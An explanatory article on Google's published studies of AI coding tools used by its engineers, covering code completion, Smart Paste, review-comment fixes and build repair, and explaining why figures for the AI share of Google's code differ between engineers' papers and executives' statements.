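# Google's measurements of AI-assisted software engineering among its own engineers

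## How do Google's engineers write code, and what has the company measured?

Google develops some of the leading AI models and employs tens of thousands of software engineers, whose code editor has AI tools built in. Since 2022 the company has published figures on how those tools affect its engineers' work. The figures have drawn interest well beyond software engineering, because a company that builds AI may develop it faster if AI speeds up its own engineers.

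The published figures are hard to compare. Some are counts of characters, some are times in minutes, and others are counts of finished changes over many months. The figures for very large projects rest partly on an engineer's guess at how much effort the work would have taken by hand. Each figure covers a different part of the process from writing code to releasing it to Google's users, so it helps to follow one change through that process.

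### One change, from the editor to the users

Most of Google's code sits in a single repository, called the monorepo. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, an article from 2016, put its size at about two billion lines and reported that 95% of the company's developers used it. Those figures are old, but *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) still describes the same repository and much the same workflow.

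The engineer starts by opening a workspace, a private view of the whole repository that stores only the files they change. They edit in Cider V, Google's internal variant of Microsoft's VS Code editor. Most of the AI tools that Google has measured are used during editing. These tools run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and code and can write and edit both.

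- Code completion shows a suggestion in grey as the engineer types, from a few words to several lines, and one key accepts it.
- Smart Paste adapts pasted code to its new surroundings. If the engineer copies a logging line from a neighbouring file, the feature may offer to change the names in it to fit.
- Transform Code edits code in response to a short written instruction, such as "add tests". The engineer has to call it up, while completion appears unasked.

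The engineer then compiles the code and checks that it works, and Google's "presubmit" system runs further automatic tests and analyses before any change can enter the repository. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) lists an AI feature for this stage too, which predicts fixes for failed builds.

The engineer then uploads the work as a changelist, a self-contained code change that colleagues review before it enters the shared codebase (usually called a pull request outside Google). According to Google's book *Software Engineering at Google*, the engineer sends the changelist to one or more reviewers, who comment on it in a tool named Critique. The engineer then revises it and uploads a new version. They may repeat this process several times before a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me".

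A code change needs three approvals. Another engineer must agree that the code does what its author says and that others can understand it. An owner of the directory must agree that the code belongs there. Someone with "readability", a qualification that Google grants for each programming language, must accept its style. One reviewer often gives all three approvals, and an author who owns the directory and has readability needs only the approval of another engineer. Chandra and Tabachnyk describe an AI feature that proposes edits to resolve reviewers' comments.

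Once the approvals are in, the author submits the changelist, and every other developer can immediately see and use the new code. Google's systems rebuild the software that depends on it and automatically undo a change that breaks many builds. Users may not see the change yet, because teams cut each release from a snapshot of the repository and often put new code behind a flag, a setting that switches the code on or off without a new release. Teams can then quickly turn off a feature that causes problems. None of the AI features on Chandra and Tabachnyk's 2024 list applies to these steps after approval.

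An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human input in between. It might edit the logging code, run the tests and fix what failed before an engineer looks at anything. Google Research's *Software engineering* page lists several 2026 papers on agents inside the company. Most of the productivity figures, however, come from the earlier tools, in which a person accepts or rejects one suggestion at a time.

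### Four kinds of measurement

Google can measure a great deal because its tools keep detailed logs of edits, pastes, build results, review comments and submissions. It has published four kinds of results from these logs and related studies.

**Usage** is the amount of code that comes from AI. If an engineer types 60 characters and accepts another 40 from AI suggestions, the AI share of code is 40%. Google has published this share both with and without pasted text in the total. It also measures the acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown long enough to be read, which Google sets at 750 milliseconds. Neither figure measures speed, because checking the 40 suggested characters might take as long as typing them, or longer. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) calls such figures "proxy"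 metrics for productivity.

Google's leadership has nonetheless mostly quoted usage figures in public. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) traces the 75% figure to an April statement by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reports that by October Pichai was saying that the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

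To measure **time on a set task**, researchers give every engineer the same assignment and time how long it takes. If engineers without AI take 100 minutes on average and engineers with AI take 80, AI has cut the time by 20%. The result depends on when timing starts and stops. Paradis and colleagues started timing when an engineer created the workspace for the task and stopped at the engineer's last action in the editor. The total included searching for code and debugging, but not waiting for a reviewer, because the task was over once the tests passed.

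**Output over months** is measured on ordinary work, mainly by changelist throughput, the number of changelists a developer submits per month. A changelist counts only after it has passed review, so throughput covers more of the development process than timing a task does. But a changelist may be one line or a thousand, so a developer who starts splitting work into smaller pieces will score higher without having done more. Tabachnyk and colleagues therefore also tracked active coding time, the hands-on time in coding tools spent preparing a changelist, and took account of changelist size. Their third measure was the time developers spend away from the editor looking things up.

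*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* reports that on a typical workday around 2015, Google's developers committed 16,000 changes and automated systems committed another 24,000. Automated systems, mostly simpler than LLMs, were making 60% of the changes years before LLMs wrote any code at Google. A total for the whole repository would therefore reveal little about the company's engineers, which is a good reason to count changes per developer.

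Google reports **estimated savings on a whole project** for code migrations, which are systematic changes across a codebase, such as replacing a data type everywhere it is used. Because nobody carries out the same migration both with and without AI, the engineers record how much time the project took with AI and estimate how much it would have taken by hand. If it took six months of one person's work and they think it would otherwise have taken twelve, they report a saving of half. The twelve-month figure is a judgement by people who know the work well but may also have built the tool.

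### Experiments, observation and chance

An A/B test gives a feature to some users and compares them with users who lack it. Because users are assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the feature. Google runs these tests on its engineers during their normal work, often with thousands of people in each group.

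Google ran a randomised trial in which researchers recruited engineers, gave them all the same task and randomly chose which of them could use AI.

In an observational study, researchers compare people who chose to use a tool with people who did not, and try to correct for differences between the two groups. This is difficult because an engineer might, for example, start using an AI editing tool in the same month that they finish planning and begin coding. One common correction is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the group that adopted the tool with the change in the group that did not.

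Even given that weakness, Tabachnyk and colleagues see practical reasons not to run A/B tests on everything. A tool's effects take months to settle, and a test that long is costly and keeps the tool from part of the workforce until it ends. An observational study suited Transform Code because engineers adopted the tool gradually, at different times. This method would not have worked for code completion, which appears automatically and so has no clear moment of adoption.

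Chance affects every such result, and a 95% confidence interval shows roughly how much. The interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. If a study found a 15% saving in time with an interval from −3% to 30%, the data would be compatible with no saving, because the range includes zero, but they would fit a saving of 15% better.

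Studying more people narrows the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. An observational study of tens of thousands of engineers can therefore produce a very narrow interval around a wrong number if the engineers who adopted the tool differed from the rest in some way that the logs did not record.

### Turning time saved into speed gained

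Google reports some results as cuts in time and others as gains in output, which are on different scales. Suppose a task used to take T hours and AI removes a fraction r of that time. The task now takes (1 − r)T hours, so an engineer's output rises from 1/T to 1/((1 − r)T) tasks per hour, a factor of 1/(1 − r).

Cutting the time per task by 21% multiplies the number of tasks per hour by 1/0.79, or about 1.27, a gain of 27%. The two percentages are close for small cuts (10% less time means 11% more tasks per hour), but the gap widens quickly as the cut grows. Halving the time doubles the tasks per hour, a gain of 100%. Conversely, a gain of g in tasks per hour corresponds to a cut in time of g/(1 + g).

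Reductions in time are easily confused with increases in speed. Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI shortened the time on their task by about 21%, and later in the same paper they call this a 21% increase in development speed. Taking 21% less time is equivalent to a speed increase of about 27%. They also compare their 21% with an outside result, a 26% rise in pull requests that Cui and colleagues found among users of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. The comparable figures are 27% and 26%, although the first comes from a single task and the second from everyday work.

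The conversion applies only to the timed hours, which exclude the wait for code review. An engineer who writes the logging change 27% faster still waits just as long for the reviewer.

### The main publications

The series began with a 2022 post by Tabachnyk and Nikolov, *ML-enhanced code completion improves developer productivity*, about an early completion model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A 2025 paper by Nikolov and colleagues, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, covers the migration work. Some tools have their own papers, including the feature for review comments (Froemmgen and colleagues, 2024) and Smart Paste (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

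| Date | Publication | Tool | Design | People | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tabachnyk and Nikolov | Early code completion | Comparison with a control group | Over 10,000 | Time between builds and tests |
| June 2024 | Chandra and Tabachnyk | Completion, Smart Paste, review-comment fixes | Usage logs | No count given | AI share of code, acceptance rate, share of comments addressed with AI |
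| 2024 | Paradis and colleagues | Completion, Smart Paste, edits from written instructions | Randomised trial | 96 | Time on task |
| 2025 | Nikolov and colleagues | LLM tools for migrations | Case studies | Project teams | Estimated savings |
| 2026 | Tabachnyk and colleagues | Code completion | A/B test, two weeks | Over 2,500 per group | Acceptance rate, AI share of code |
| 2026 | Tabachnyk and colleagues | Transform Code | A/B test, about a month | Over 10,000 per group | Instructions sent, number of users |
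| 2026 | Tabachnyk and colleagues | Transform Code | Observational study, November 2023 to December 2024 | About 36,000 adopters and 18,000 others | Changelist throughput, active coding time, time spent looking things up |
| April 2026 | Pichai's statement, in EconoTimes | AI tools in general | Company statement | No count given | AI's share of new code |
| 2026 | Google Research | Rule files that steer agents | Qualitative study | 12 | How developers write and check the rules |
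| 2026 | Google Research | Bug-repair agents | Test on 120 reported bugs | None | Plausible fixes and tests that reproduce the bug |

All of these figures come from Google, often from the people who build the tools. Satish Chandra, an engineer in the group responsible for Google's coding tools, is an author of four of the publications in the table, including the trial and the large observational study. Paradis and colleagues concede that they could not fully remove the risk in judging their own team's product. They say they had little choice, because developers outside Google have no access to the tools and the company's intellectual property rules made it difficult to hand the study to an outside firm.

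## What did tests of AI features in everyday coding tools find?

Google has tested AI features for completing code, pasting code, answering reviewers' comments and repairing failed builds. All the tests took place during engineers' ordinary work, and most counted how often engineers accepted a suggestion. Google has published an effect on working time only for code completion and build repair.

### How code completion works

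As an engineer types, the editor sends the code around the cursor to a language model, which predicts what comes next. The engineer presses Tab to accept the prediction or keeps typing to ignore it.

Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022), in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, described the code completion tool Google's engineers had in 2022. Its model had about 0.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and took 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) around the cursor as input. Google trained it on the monorepo by hiding the rest of a line, and sometimes a few lines after it, and having the model fill the gap. For longer suggestions, the system ran this single-line model repeatedly, deciding after each line whether to continue.

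A model that reads so little code at a time can suggest a call to a function that does not exist or has changed since the model was trained. Google therefore paired it with a "semantic engine", an older kind of software that follows fixed rules and can access the whole repository. The engine checks whether the things named in a suggestion exist, whether a function call has the right number of arguments and whether each value has the right type. The editor shows only suggestions that pass, and the whole process takes less than a tenth of a second.

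In Go, about 8% of the model's suggestions would not have compiled, and the checks removed 80% of those. Within six weeks, acceptance of single-line suggestions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in languages without checks. Removing unusable suggestions automatically raises the acceptance rate, but in Go this explains a rise of only about 7%. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that the rest came from engineers trusting the tool more. That is plausible, although the languages with and without checks may have differed in other ways.

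### The 6% result from 2022

Over three months, Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared more than 10,000 Google developers who had code completion with a control group without it. They measured coding iteration time, which is the time between one build or test run and the next. It was 6% shorter for developers with single-line completion.

Tabachnyk and Nikolov report this result at a 90% confidence level, looser than the usual 95%. If completion had no effect, chance would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. They give no confidence interval for the 6%, but if the result only just met the 90% standard, the interval would run from about zero to about 12%. They also do not explain how they chose the control group, so it is unclear whether the comparison was a true A/B test.

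Iterations could also get shorter without the whole task getting faster, if code completion led engineers to build more often, after smaller edits.

The 6% reduction in iteration time is a little surprising, because completion supplied only about 3% of new code at the time. Engineers spend much of each iteration reading and thinking, so saved typing alone could hardly shorten it that much. Good suggestions may also spare engineers from looking up function names or arguments, or the true effect may have been smaller than 6%. The post originally also reported that developers switched context less often, but Google removed that statement in September 2022 because it could not confirm the effect with statistical significance.

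The model behind this result is long obsolete. Tabachnyk and colleagues report no comparable figure for completion's effect on time in their 2026 paper on the model's successor.

### Larger models and faster suggestions

Larger models make better suggestions, but they cost more to run and take longer to produce them, and a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the engineer has typed the line. Tabachnyk and colleagues used several methods to keep the delay short.

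Google used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and a larger model checks the whole draft at once. The larger model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, which takes less time than producing every token itself. Google also chose the smallest model it could and made up for the lost quality by training it further on carefully selected examples. It capped the model's input at about 8,000 tokens and its output at 128.

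Fast typing caused a separate problem, because every keystroke changes the model's input and a prediction can be out of date before it appears. Suggestions could also change even when the earlier one still fitted. For example, the model might suggest `Build` after the letter `B`, then `Bundle` after `Bu`.

Google's solution was a cache, which stores recent predictions for reuse. If the model has already predicted `Build` and the engineer types `Bu`, the cache supplies the missing `ild` without running the model again. When several stored predictions fit, the system uses the oldest, which keeps the suggestion steady. The system prepares a new request only when nothing fits, and that request waits in a queue if two others are already running.

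The cache answered 35% of requests and cut the median delay by 9%. Engineers saw more suggestions, their acceptance rate rose by 17%, and the AI share of code rose by 41%. So changing when suggestions appeared greatly increased usage without a better model. Tabachnyk and colleagues do not describe a control group for this change.

### The test of a fuller prompt

Google ran an A/B test on the context that the model receives. A language model can only use what is in its prompt, the text it receives as input, and the prompt has limited room. The code most useful for the next line may be elsewhere in the file or in a different file.

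To fill the prompt, the new system first collected the engineer's recent edits in all open files, then searched those files for passages that shared words with the code around the cursor. The search ignored capitalization and split names into words, so `ComputeAnnualBalance()` matched `annual_balance`. Recent edits always ranked above text matches.

The system then added each passage to the prompt together with the headings of the code that enclosed it. A line from inside a function, for example, came with the line that names the function and its inputs, even if the two were hundreds of lines apart. A short marker replaced any code left out. The prompt could therefore show where each passage belonged without including whole files.

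Google randomly assigned more than 2,500 engineers to each group and compared the groups for two weeks. With the fuller prompt, the acceptance rate rose by 5% and the AI share of code by 11%. But the model had more input to process, so the median delay grew by 46%, and engineers saw 5% fewer suggestions.

If both 5% figures are relative changes, they nearly cancel out (1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1), so engineers accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the higher AI share must have come mostly from longer suggestions. That may well be an improvement, but the test does not show whether engineers finished their work sooner, and they waited longer for each suggestion.

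Across all of these changes, acceptance of completions has risen a good deal since 2022.

| Period | Suggestions | Acceptance rate | Average characters per accepted suggestion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Single-line | 25% | 21 | Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
| 2022 | Multi-line | 34% | 73 | Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
| June 2024 | Code completion | 37% | Not given | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| March 2025 | Code completion | 45% | 62 | Tabachnyk and colleagues |

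Comparisons with other companies are less certain. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that users accepted about 30% of the suggestions shown in editors made by the software company JetBrains. Google leaves out rejected suggestions that were visible for less than 750 milliseconds, which raises its acceptance rate. That rule may explain some of the gap between Google's 45% and JetBrains's 30%.

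### Why an accepted suggestion may save no time

Code suggestions save time only if engineers spend less time reading them, including the ones they reject, than they would have spent typing the code they accept. Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let a be the acceptance rate, w the seconds an engineer would need to write the code by hand, f the seconds spent correcting an accepted suggestion, and r the seconds spent reading any suggestion, accepted or not. The average time saved per suggestion is then

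a(w − f) − r.

In Google's March 2025 figures, engineers accepted 45% of suggestions, and accepted suggestions averaged 62 characters. Typing that much at five characters a second would take about 12 seconds. If reading each suggestion takes two seconds and none need correcting, completion saves an average of about 3.6 seconds per suggestion shown. If engineers spend an average of eight seconds correcting each accepted suggestion, completion saves no time. The typing speed and reading time here are only illustrations. Google has published the acceptance rate and the number of characters, but not the reading time or correction time.

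A higher acceptance rate can go with a smaller time saving. By the same formula, 37% acceptance with four seconds of corrections saves about one second per suggestion, more than 45% acceptance with eight seconds of corrections. Engineers might accept more because the suggestions are better, or because they have become used to taking a rough draft and fixing it. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites earlier research in which developers often accepted a suggestion and put off checking it until later. The acceptance rate does not account for that later work.

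Acceptance also varies with the developer and the type of file. Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion*, analysed a million multi-line suggestions seen by 59,000 Google developers. Developers with readability, Google's style qualification for a language, had 31% higher odds of accepting a suggestion in that language. The odds of acceptance were 21% lower in test files than in other files. If developers accepted 40% of suggestions in other files, for example, they would accept about 35% in test files.

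These are correlations, but they mean that Google's overall acceptance rate could change because engineers spent a month writing tests, even if the tool stayed the same. Developers accepted only about half of the suggestions that the model was extremely confident they would accept. Brown and colleagues also point out that a suggestion counts as accepted even if the developer deletes it immediately afterward.

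A measure of time or throughput avoids much of this difficulty because it includes the effort of reading, correcting and rejecting suggestions as well as the benefits. It is noisier and needs more people or a longer test. But a good measure of time can show that a feature wastes time, even though its acceptance rate can stay high.

### Smart Paste

Google trained the Smart Paste model on records of what engineers did after pasting code, including the 28% of pastes after which they made no edits nearby. Those examples taught the model when to leave a paste unchanged.

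*Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Revaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of Google's Gemini model trained on more than seven million such examples in 24 languages. When an engineer pastes something, the system gives the model the pasted code and as much of the surrounding file as fits within 4,096 tokens. It takes lines from just above and below the paste and from the top of the file, where programmers usually list the libraries they use. The model returns only the edits, which keeps its answer short. After about a third of a second, the editor shows them in place, with deletions struck through, and the engineer can press Tab to accept them.

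Forte and Revaj (2024), in *Smart Paste for context-aware adjustments to pasted code*, studied about 40,000 engineers who used the feature and reported an acceptance rate of 42.5%. Out of 1,000 pastes, the model made a confident suggestion for 484. Of those suggestions, 163 counted as shown because they stayed on screen for more than half a second, a shorter threshold than the 750 milliseconds Google uses for completion. Engineers accepted 69, which is 42.5% of the suggestions shown, but only 14% of the suggestions made and 6.9% of all pastes.

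Many suggestions disappeared because any cursor movement dismissed them. In an early trial with about 3,000 engineers, about 27% of suggestions disappeared within half a second. Keeping them on screen for at least 1.5 seconds raised acceptance by about 15%. Nguyen and colleagues later reported a 30.4% gain from the same kind of change, after Google had extended the minimum to two seconds. Engineers may have benefited because they could now use good suggestions they had been losing, although the predictions themselves were no better than before.

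By 2025 the acceptance rate for suggested edits to pasted code had reached 45% in Google's main editor. The rate had risen even during periods when the model stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that engineers had learned to accept imperfect suggestions because adjusting them was quicker than fixing the original paste. In an offline test, the model produced exactly the right edit for only 33.5% of the pastes that needed one, though its wrong answers were usually close to the right edit.

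Nguyen and colleagues checked how much accepted code stayed in the file. After 30 minutes, about 58% of the characters that Smart Paste added were still there, compared with 54% for code completion, so engineers often changed or deleted accepted code soon afterward. This doesn't necessarily mean the suggestions were wrong, because engineers constantly rewrite their own code too, and the paper gives no survival rate for code typed by hand.

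An accepted Smart Paste suggestion changes about 22 characters on average. Nguyen and colleagues count these as keystrokes saved, and so does *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026), which repeats the 45% acceptance rate. At five characters a second, 22 keystrokes take a little over four seconds. With 45% acceptance and two seconds of reading per suggestion, the time saved on typing would about equal the time spent reading. Any larger benefit would have to come from something other than saved typing, such as not having to find each place that needs a change.

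Smart Paste is convenient and many people like it, but the total time it saves is probably modest, and it would hardly speed up a company by itself. Forte and Revaj write that engineers accept hundreds of thousands of suggestions a week. Even 900,000 suggestions among 40,000 engineers would be fewer than 25 each. If each one saved ten seconds, which is a generous estimate, an engineer would save about four minutes a week.

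### Edits that answer reviewers' comments

Code review takes more of an engineer's time than fixing pasted code. After sending a changelist for review, an engineer actively works on it for about 60 minutes on average before submitting it. This time grows almost in proportion to the number of comments. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that proposes the edit a reviewer has asked for.

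When a reviewer writes a remark such as "check that this is not null before assigning it", the system inserts it into the code as an ordinary code comment at the line it refers to, and the model predicts the edit that would resolve it. Google trained the model on past reviews, which contain both the reviewers' comments and the changes programmers made in response. The model also estimates how likely each prediction is to be correct, and the system discards those below a threshold. In the first version, Google set the threshold so that about half of the remaining suggestions would be correct.

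Some reviewers disliked that an AI interpreted their comments without showing them the result. The second version therefore shows the proposed edit while the reviewer is still typing, and the reviewer can reject it before the author sees it. With this extra check, Google lowered its target for the share of correct suggestions from 50% to 40% and showed more suggestions.

| Share of reviewers' comments | First version | Second version |
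|---|---|---|
| The model made a confident prediction | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| The reviewer let the suggestion through | No such step | 33.1% |
| The author opened the suggestion | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| The author applied the suggestion | 4.9% | 7.5% |

The figures for the first version come from a three-month deployment to half of Google's engineers. Chandra and Tabachnyk report that by June 2024, authors were using AI to address more than 8% of comments. This measure is stricter than the acceptance rate for completion because the denominator includes comments for which the tool made no suggestion. In the second version, authors applied about 70% of the suggestions they opened.

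How much time this saves is much less clear. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023), in *Resolving code review comments with ML*, expected the tool to resolve hundreds of thousands of comments a year and save hundreds of thousands of hours. Even 200,000 hours spread over 900,000 comments would be 13 minutes per comment, which is a lot when all the active work after a change goes out for review averages an hour. The estimate is easier to believe with the 2024 paper's figure of tens of millions of comments a year. If the total is 20 million and the tool resolves 7.5% of them, that is 1.5 million comments, and 200,000 hours would be eight minutes per comment.

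Both versions of the claim are forecasts. Frömmgen and Kharatyan announced a 12-week A/B test of the tool's effect on overall productivity, but Frömmgen and colleagues report acceptance and give no measurement of the tool's effect on time spent.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a very similar tool at Meta. Reviews took over 5% longer with the tool because reviewers were checking the AI's edits. The slowdown went away when Meta hid the edits from reviewers unless they chose to open them, while still showing them to authors. Counting the edits that authors applied would not have revealed the problem, because the extra work fell on reviewers.

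Google's second version did the opposite and gave reviewers more to do. They rejected over a third of the predictions, each of which took some attention. But they saw the edit while writing the comment, and some told Google that this saved them from looking up a library or explaining what they meant. The net effect could be positive or negative, and Meta's result is a good reason to measure it.

### Repairing broken builds

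Google did measure time for build repair, and this is the strongest evidence for any of these four features. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes a tool for code that fails to build. Some failures are caused by missing brackets, some produce long and obscure error messages, and some come from automatic checks that reject code that would otherwise run.

Google saves the code whenever an engineer saves a file and keeps the log of every build, so it can reconstruct how engineers fixed past failures, from the first broken version to the next one that worked. When a build fails, a model trained on these records receives the current code and the error messages and predicts a repair. Automatic filters remove repairs that look unsafe or low-quality. The engineer then sees a button offering the fix and can preview, apply or discard it.

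Johnston and Tang randomly gave the tool to half of all Google developers, kept it from the other half, and compared the two for 11 weeks. They found three differences, all statistically significant:

- Developers with the tool spent about 2% less active coding time on each changelist before sending it for review.
- They spent about 2% less time on each changelist after sending it for review.
- They submitted about 2% more changelists a week.

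These results are consistent with each other. If hands-on time per changelist falls by 2% and engineers use the freed time to write more changelists, output should rise by about 2%. The effect is small for one person, roughly one extra changelist for every 50. Across 10,000 engineers, it would equal the output of about 200 more engineers, assuming that changelists are a fair measure of output.

The 2% is also an average over everyone who had the tool, including people who never used it. Johnston and Tang report that about 34% of users with a broken build in a given month apply a suggested fix. If a third of the treatment group accounted for the whole effect, the gain among those engineers would be closer to 6%.

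A real gain in output seems much more likely than a drop in changelist size, because there is no clear reason why help with broken builds would make engineers split up their work. However, Johnston and Tang do not report changelist size, and changelists that were 2% smaller would produce the same pattern with no gain in output.

The effect is smaller than the 2022 result for completion, but the evidence is better. Johnston and Tang state that assignment was random, compare half the company's developers with the other half, and measure submitted changelists, which are closer to finished work than the time between two builds. However, they do not publish confidence intervals, so the true effect could be somewhat higher or lower than 2%.

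Johnston and Tang also checked whether AI repairs caused harm, since a repair might silence an error message without solving the underlying problem, for instance by deleting the code that triggered it. They examined how often engineers had to undo a changelist after it caused trouble, and how often Google's automatic tools found new memory errors. They detected no difference between changelists written with the help of build repair and those written without it.

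This evidence is weaker than the evidence on speed. Johnston and Tang randomly assigned developers to the tool, but here they compared changelists in which developers had used a repair with changelists in which they had not, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. They also give no rates for either problem, so readers can't tell how large an increase the comparison could have missed. Every AI repair still had to pass the usual tests and human review before entering the codebase, so the finding applies to the repairs and those safeguards together.

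## What does the share of code written by AI count?

Google measured how build repair affected its engineers' output, but in public its leaders have repeatedly cited the share of code written by AI. That share depends heavily on what else is counted in the total. Google's engineers reported both 28.7% and 70.6% for the same four weeks in March 2025.

### Two formulas

Google's logs record how text enters an engineer's editor. Call the characters accepted from AI suggestions A, the characters typed by hand T and the characters pasted P. The share without pasted text is

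A / (A + T),

and the share with pasted text is

A / (A + T + P).

Tabachnyk and colleagues use the version with pasted text as their main measure and call it the "fraction of code written by ML" (machine learning). They exclude pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of complete files. They don't explain why, but presumably it is because copying a 20,000-character file takes a few seconds and would outweigh more than 300 accepted completions of average length.

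Pastes below the limit can still add many characters to the count. A 900-character function copied from another file counts as much as about 15 average completions, although the engineer pressed only a few keys.

P includes some code that is hardly new. Moving a function from the top of a file to the bottom presumably adds its full length to the pasted text. And when an engineer copies a function from a chatbot into the editor, the formula counts it as pasted even though an AI wrote it, which makes the AI share too low.

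Both versions also exclude deletions, so an engineer who spends a day tracking down a fault and fixes it by deleting one line adds nothing to either total.

### One month, two answers

The two figures for March 2025 can be combined to work out how much of Google's code that month came from AI, typing and pasting. Of every 100 characters in the total that includes pasted text, AI supplied 28.7. Those 28.7 characters were 70.6% of the AI and typed text combined, which therefore came to about 40.7 characters (28.7 / 0.706). Engineers typed about 12 of the 100 characters and pasted about 59.

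| How the text entered the editor | Characters out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepted from AI | About 29 |
| Typed by hand | About 12 |
| Pasted | About 59 |

Google has not published this breakdown, which is calculated from the two published percentages. By this calculation, there is about twice as much pasted text as AI text, and more than twice as much AI text as text typed by engineers.

Both percentages are correct, but the 70.6% is closer to what most people would mean by AI "writing" code, because it compares AI with an engineer's own typing. It doesn't exactly measure typing avoided, though. Completion often suggests a line much like one a few lines above, and accepting it raises the share even though the engineer might otherwise have copied and pasted that line.

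The two versions also have different maximums. If AI had supplied the last 12 typed characters too, the share that excludes pasted text would have reached 100%, but the share that includes it would have reached only 41% unless engineers also pasted less. So 28.7% was already more than two thirds of the most that AI could have reached by replacing typing alone.

### The engineers' figures since 2022

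Google's engineering teams have published the share of code written by AI several times. Tabachnyk and Nikolov put it at 2.6% in 2022, for single-line suggestions, without a formula that shows whether they counted pasted text. Chandra and Tabachnyk reported 50% by June 2024 and state that they left pasted text out. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) gives 67% for January 2025, with a formula that also leaves out pasted text. The comparable figure for March 2025 is 70.6%.

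The figures from June 2024 on (50%, 67% and 70.6%) form a consistent series. The small last increase makes growth look slower than it was, because each percentage point near the top of the scale represents a larger change in the ratio of accepted AI characters to typed ones. Engineers accepted one character from AI for every character they typed at 50%, about 2.0 at 67%, and about 2.4 at 70.6%.

The acceptance rate rose only from 37% to 38%, so it explains little of the rise in AI's share from 50% to 67%. The number of AI characters is the number of suggestions shown times the acceptance rate times the average length of an accepted suggestion. If engineers wrote about the same amount of text in total, the number of AI characters grew by about a third, and the higher acceptance rate accounts for less than a tenth of that growth. Nearly all of it must have come from showing more suggestions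 or longer ones. This fits the tests of code completion, in which faster and steadier suggestions did much to raise usage.

All these figures seem to cover only code completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk describe their 50% as code created "via code completion" and report Smart Paste's share, about 2%, separately.

### The executives' figures

The percentages that reached the newspapers came from Google's executives. In remarks on Alphabet's results in October 2024, Pichai (2024) said that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) lists the later figures. Pichai said "well over 30 percent" in April 2025, the chief financial officer said "nearly half" in late 2025, and Pichai announced 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn.

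Google published no method with any of these statements. It is unclear whether it counted characters, lines or whole changelists, whether it included pasted text, and which AI tools contributed. The phrase about engineers accepting the code could refer to an engineer pressing Tab in the editor or to a reviewer approving the finished changelist, and engineers change a lot of code between those two steps.

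Google does not report the percentage on a fixed schedule, as it does revenue. Pichai's prepared remarks in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) do not include it. His remarks in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), from the week after the 75% announcement, also leave it out, but they describe engineers directing teams of autonomous agents and "building at a faster velocity".

The 75% figure was still current in the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes used it on October 21. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), published eight days later, covers Pichai's comments on search and the Gemini app but gives no newer percentage.

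| Date | AI share of code | Source | Pasted text in the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.6% | Tabachnyk and Nikolov | Not stated |
| June 2024 | 50% | Chandra and Tabachnyk | No |
| October 2024 | Over 25% | Pichai | Not stated |
| January 2025 | 67% | Nikolov and colleagues | No |
| March 2025 | 70.6% | Tabachnyk and colleagues | No |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | Tabachnyk and colleagues | Yes, except large pastes |
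| April 2025 | Well over 30% | Pichai, in Free Press Journal | Not stated |
| Autumn 2025 | About 50% | Pichai, in Free Press Journal | Not stated |
| April 2026 | 75% | Pichai, in Free Press Journal | Not stated |

### Can the two series be joined?

The figures in the table can't be read as a single series. Doing so would wrongly suggest that AI's share halved between June and October 2024 and fell sharply again in the spring of 2025.

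The early executive figures fit the formula that includes pasted text in the total. Suppose pasted text always made up 59% of the total, as in March 2025. Then the 50% of June 2024 becomes about 20%, and the 67% of January 2025 becomes about 27%. Pichai's "more than a quarter", from October 2024, falls between the two. The "well over 30 percent" of April 2025 is somewhat higher than the 28.7% of the month before, but adding the characters from Smart Paste and Transform Code might account for the difference. So the executives were probably using something like this formula, with more tools included. This is inferred from the arithmetic, and Google has not confirmed it.

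The later figures are harder to explain. If engineers had typed and pasted as much as they did in March 2025, AI would have had to supply about 2.5 times as many characters as it did then to reach 50%, and about 7.5 times as many to reach 75%. That could have happened, since an agent can write an entire changelist from a few sentences of instruction. But an agent's code may never appear in the editor as a suggestion to accept, so Google would probably have had to change what it counts to include that code.

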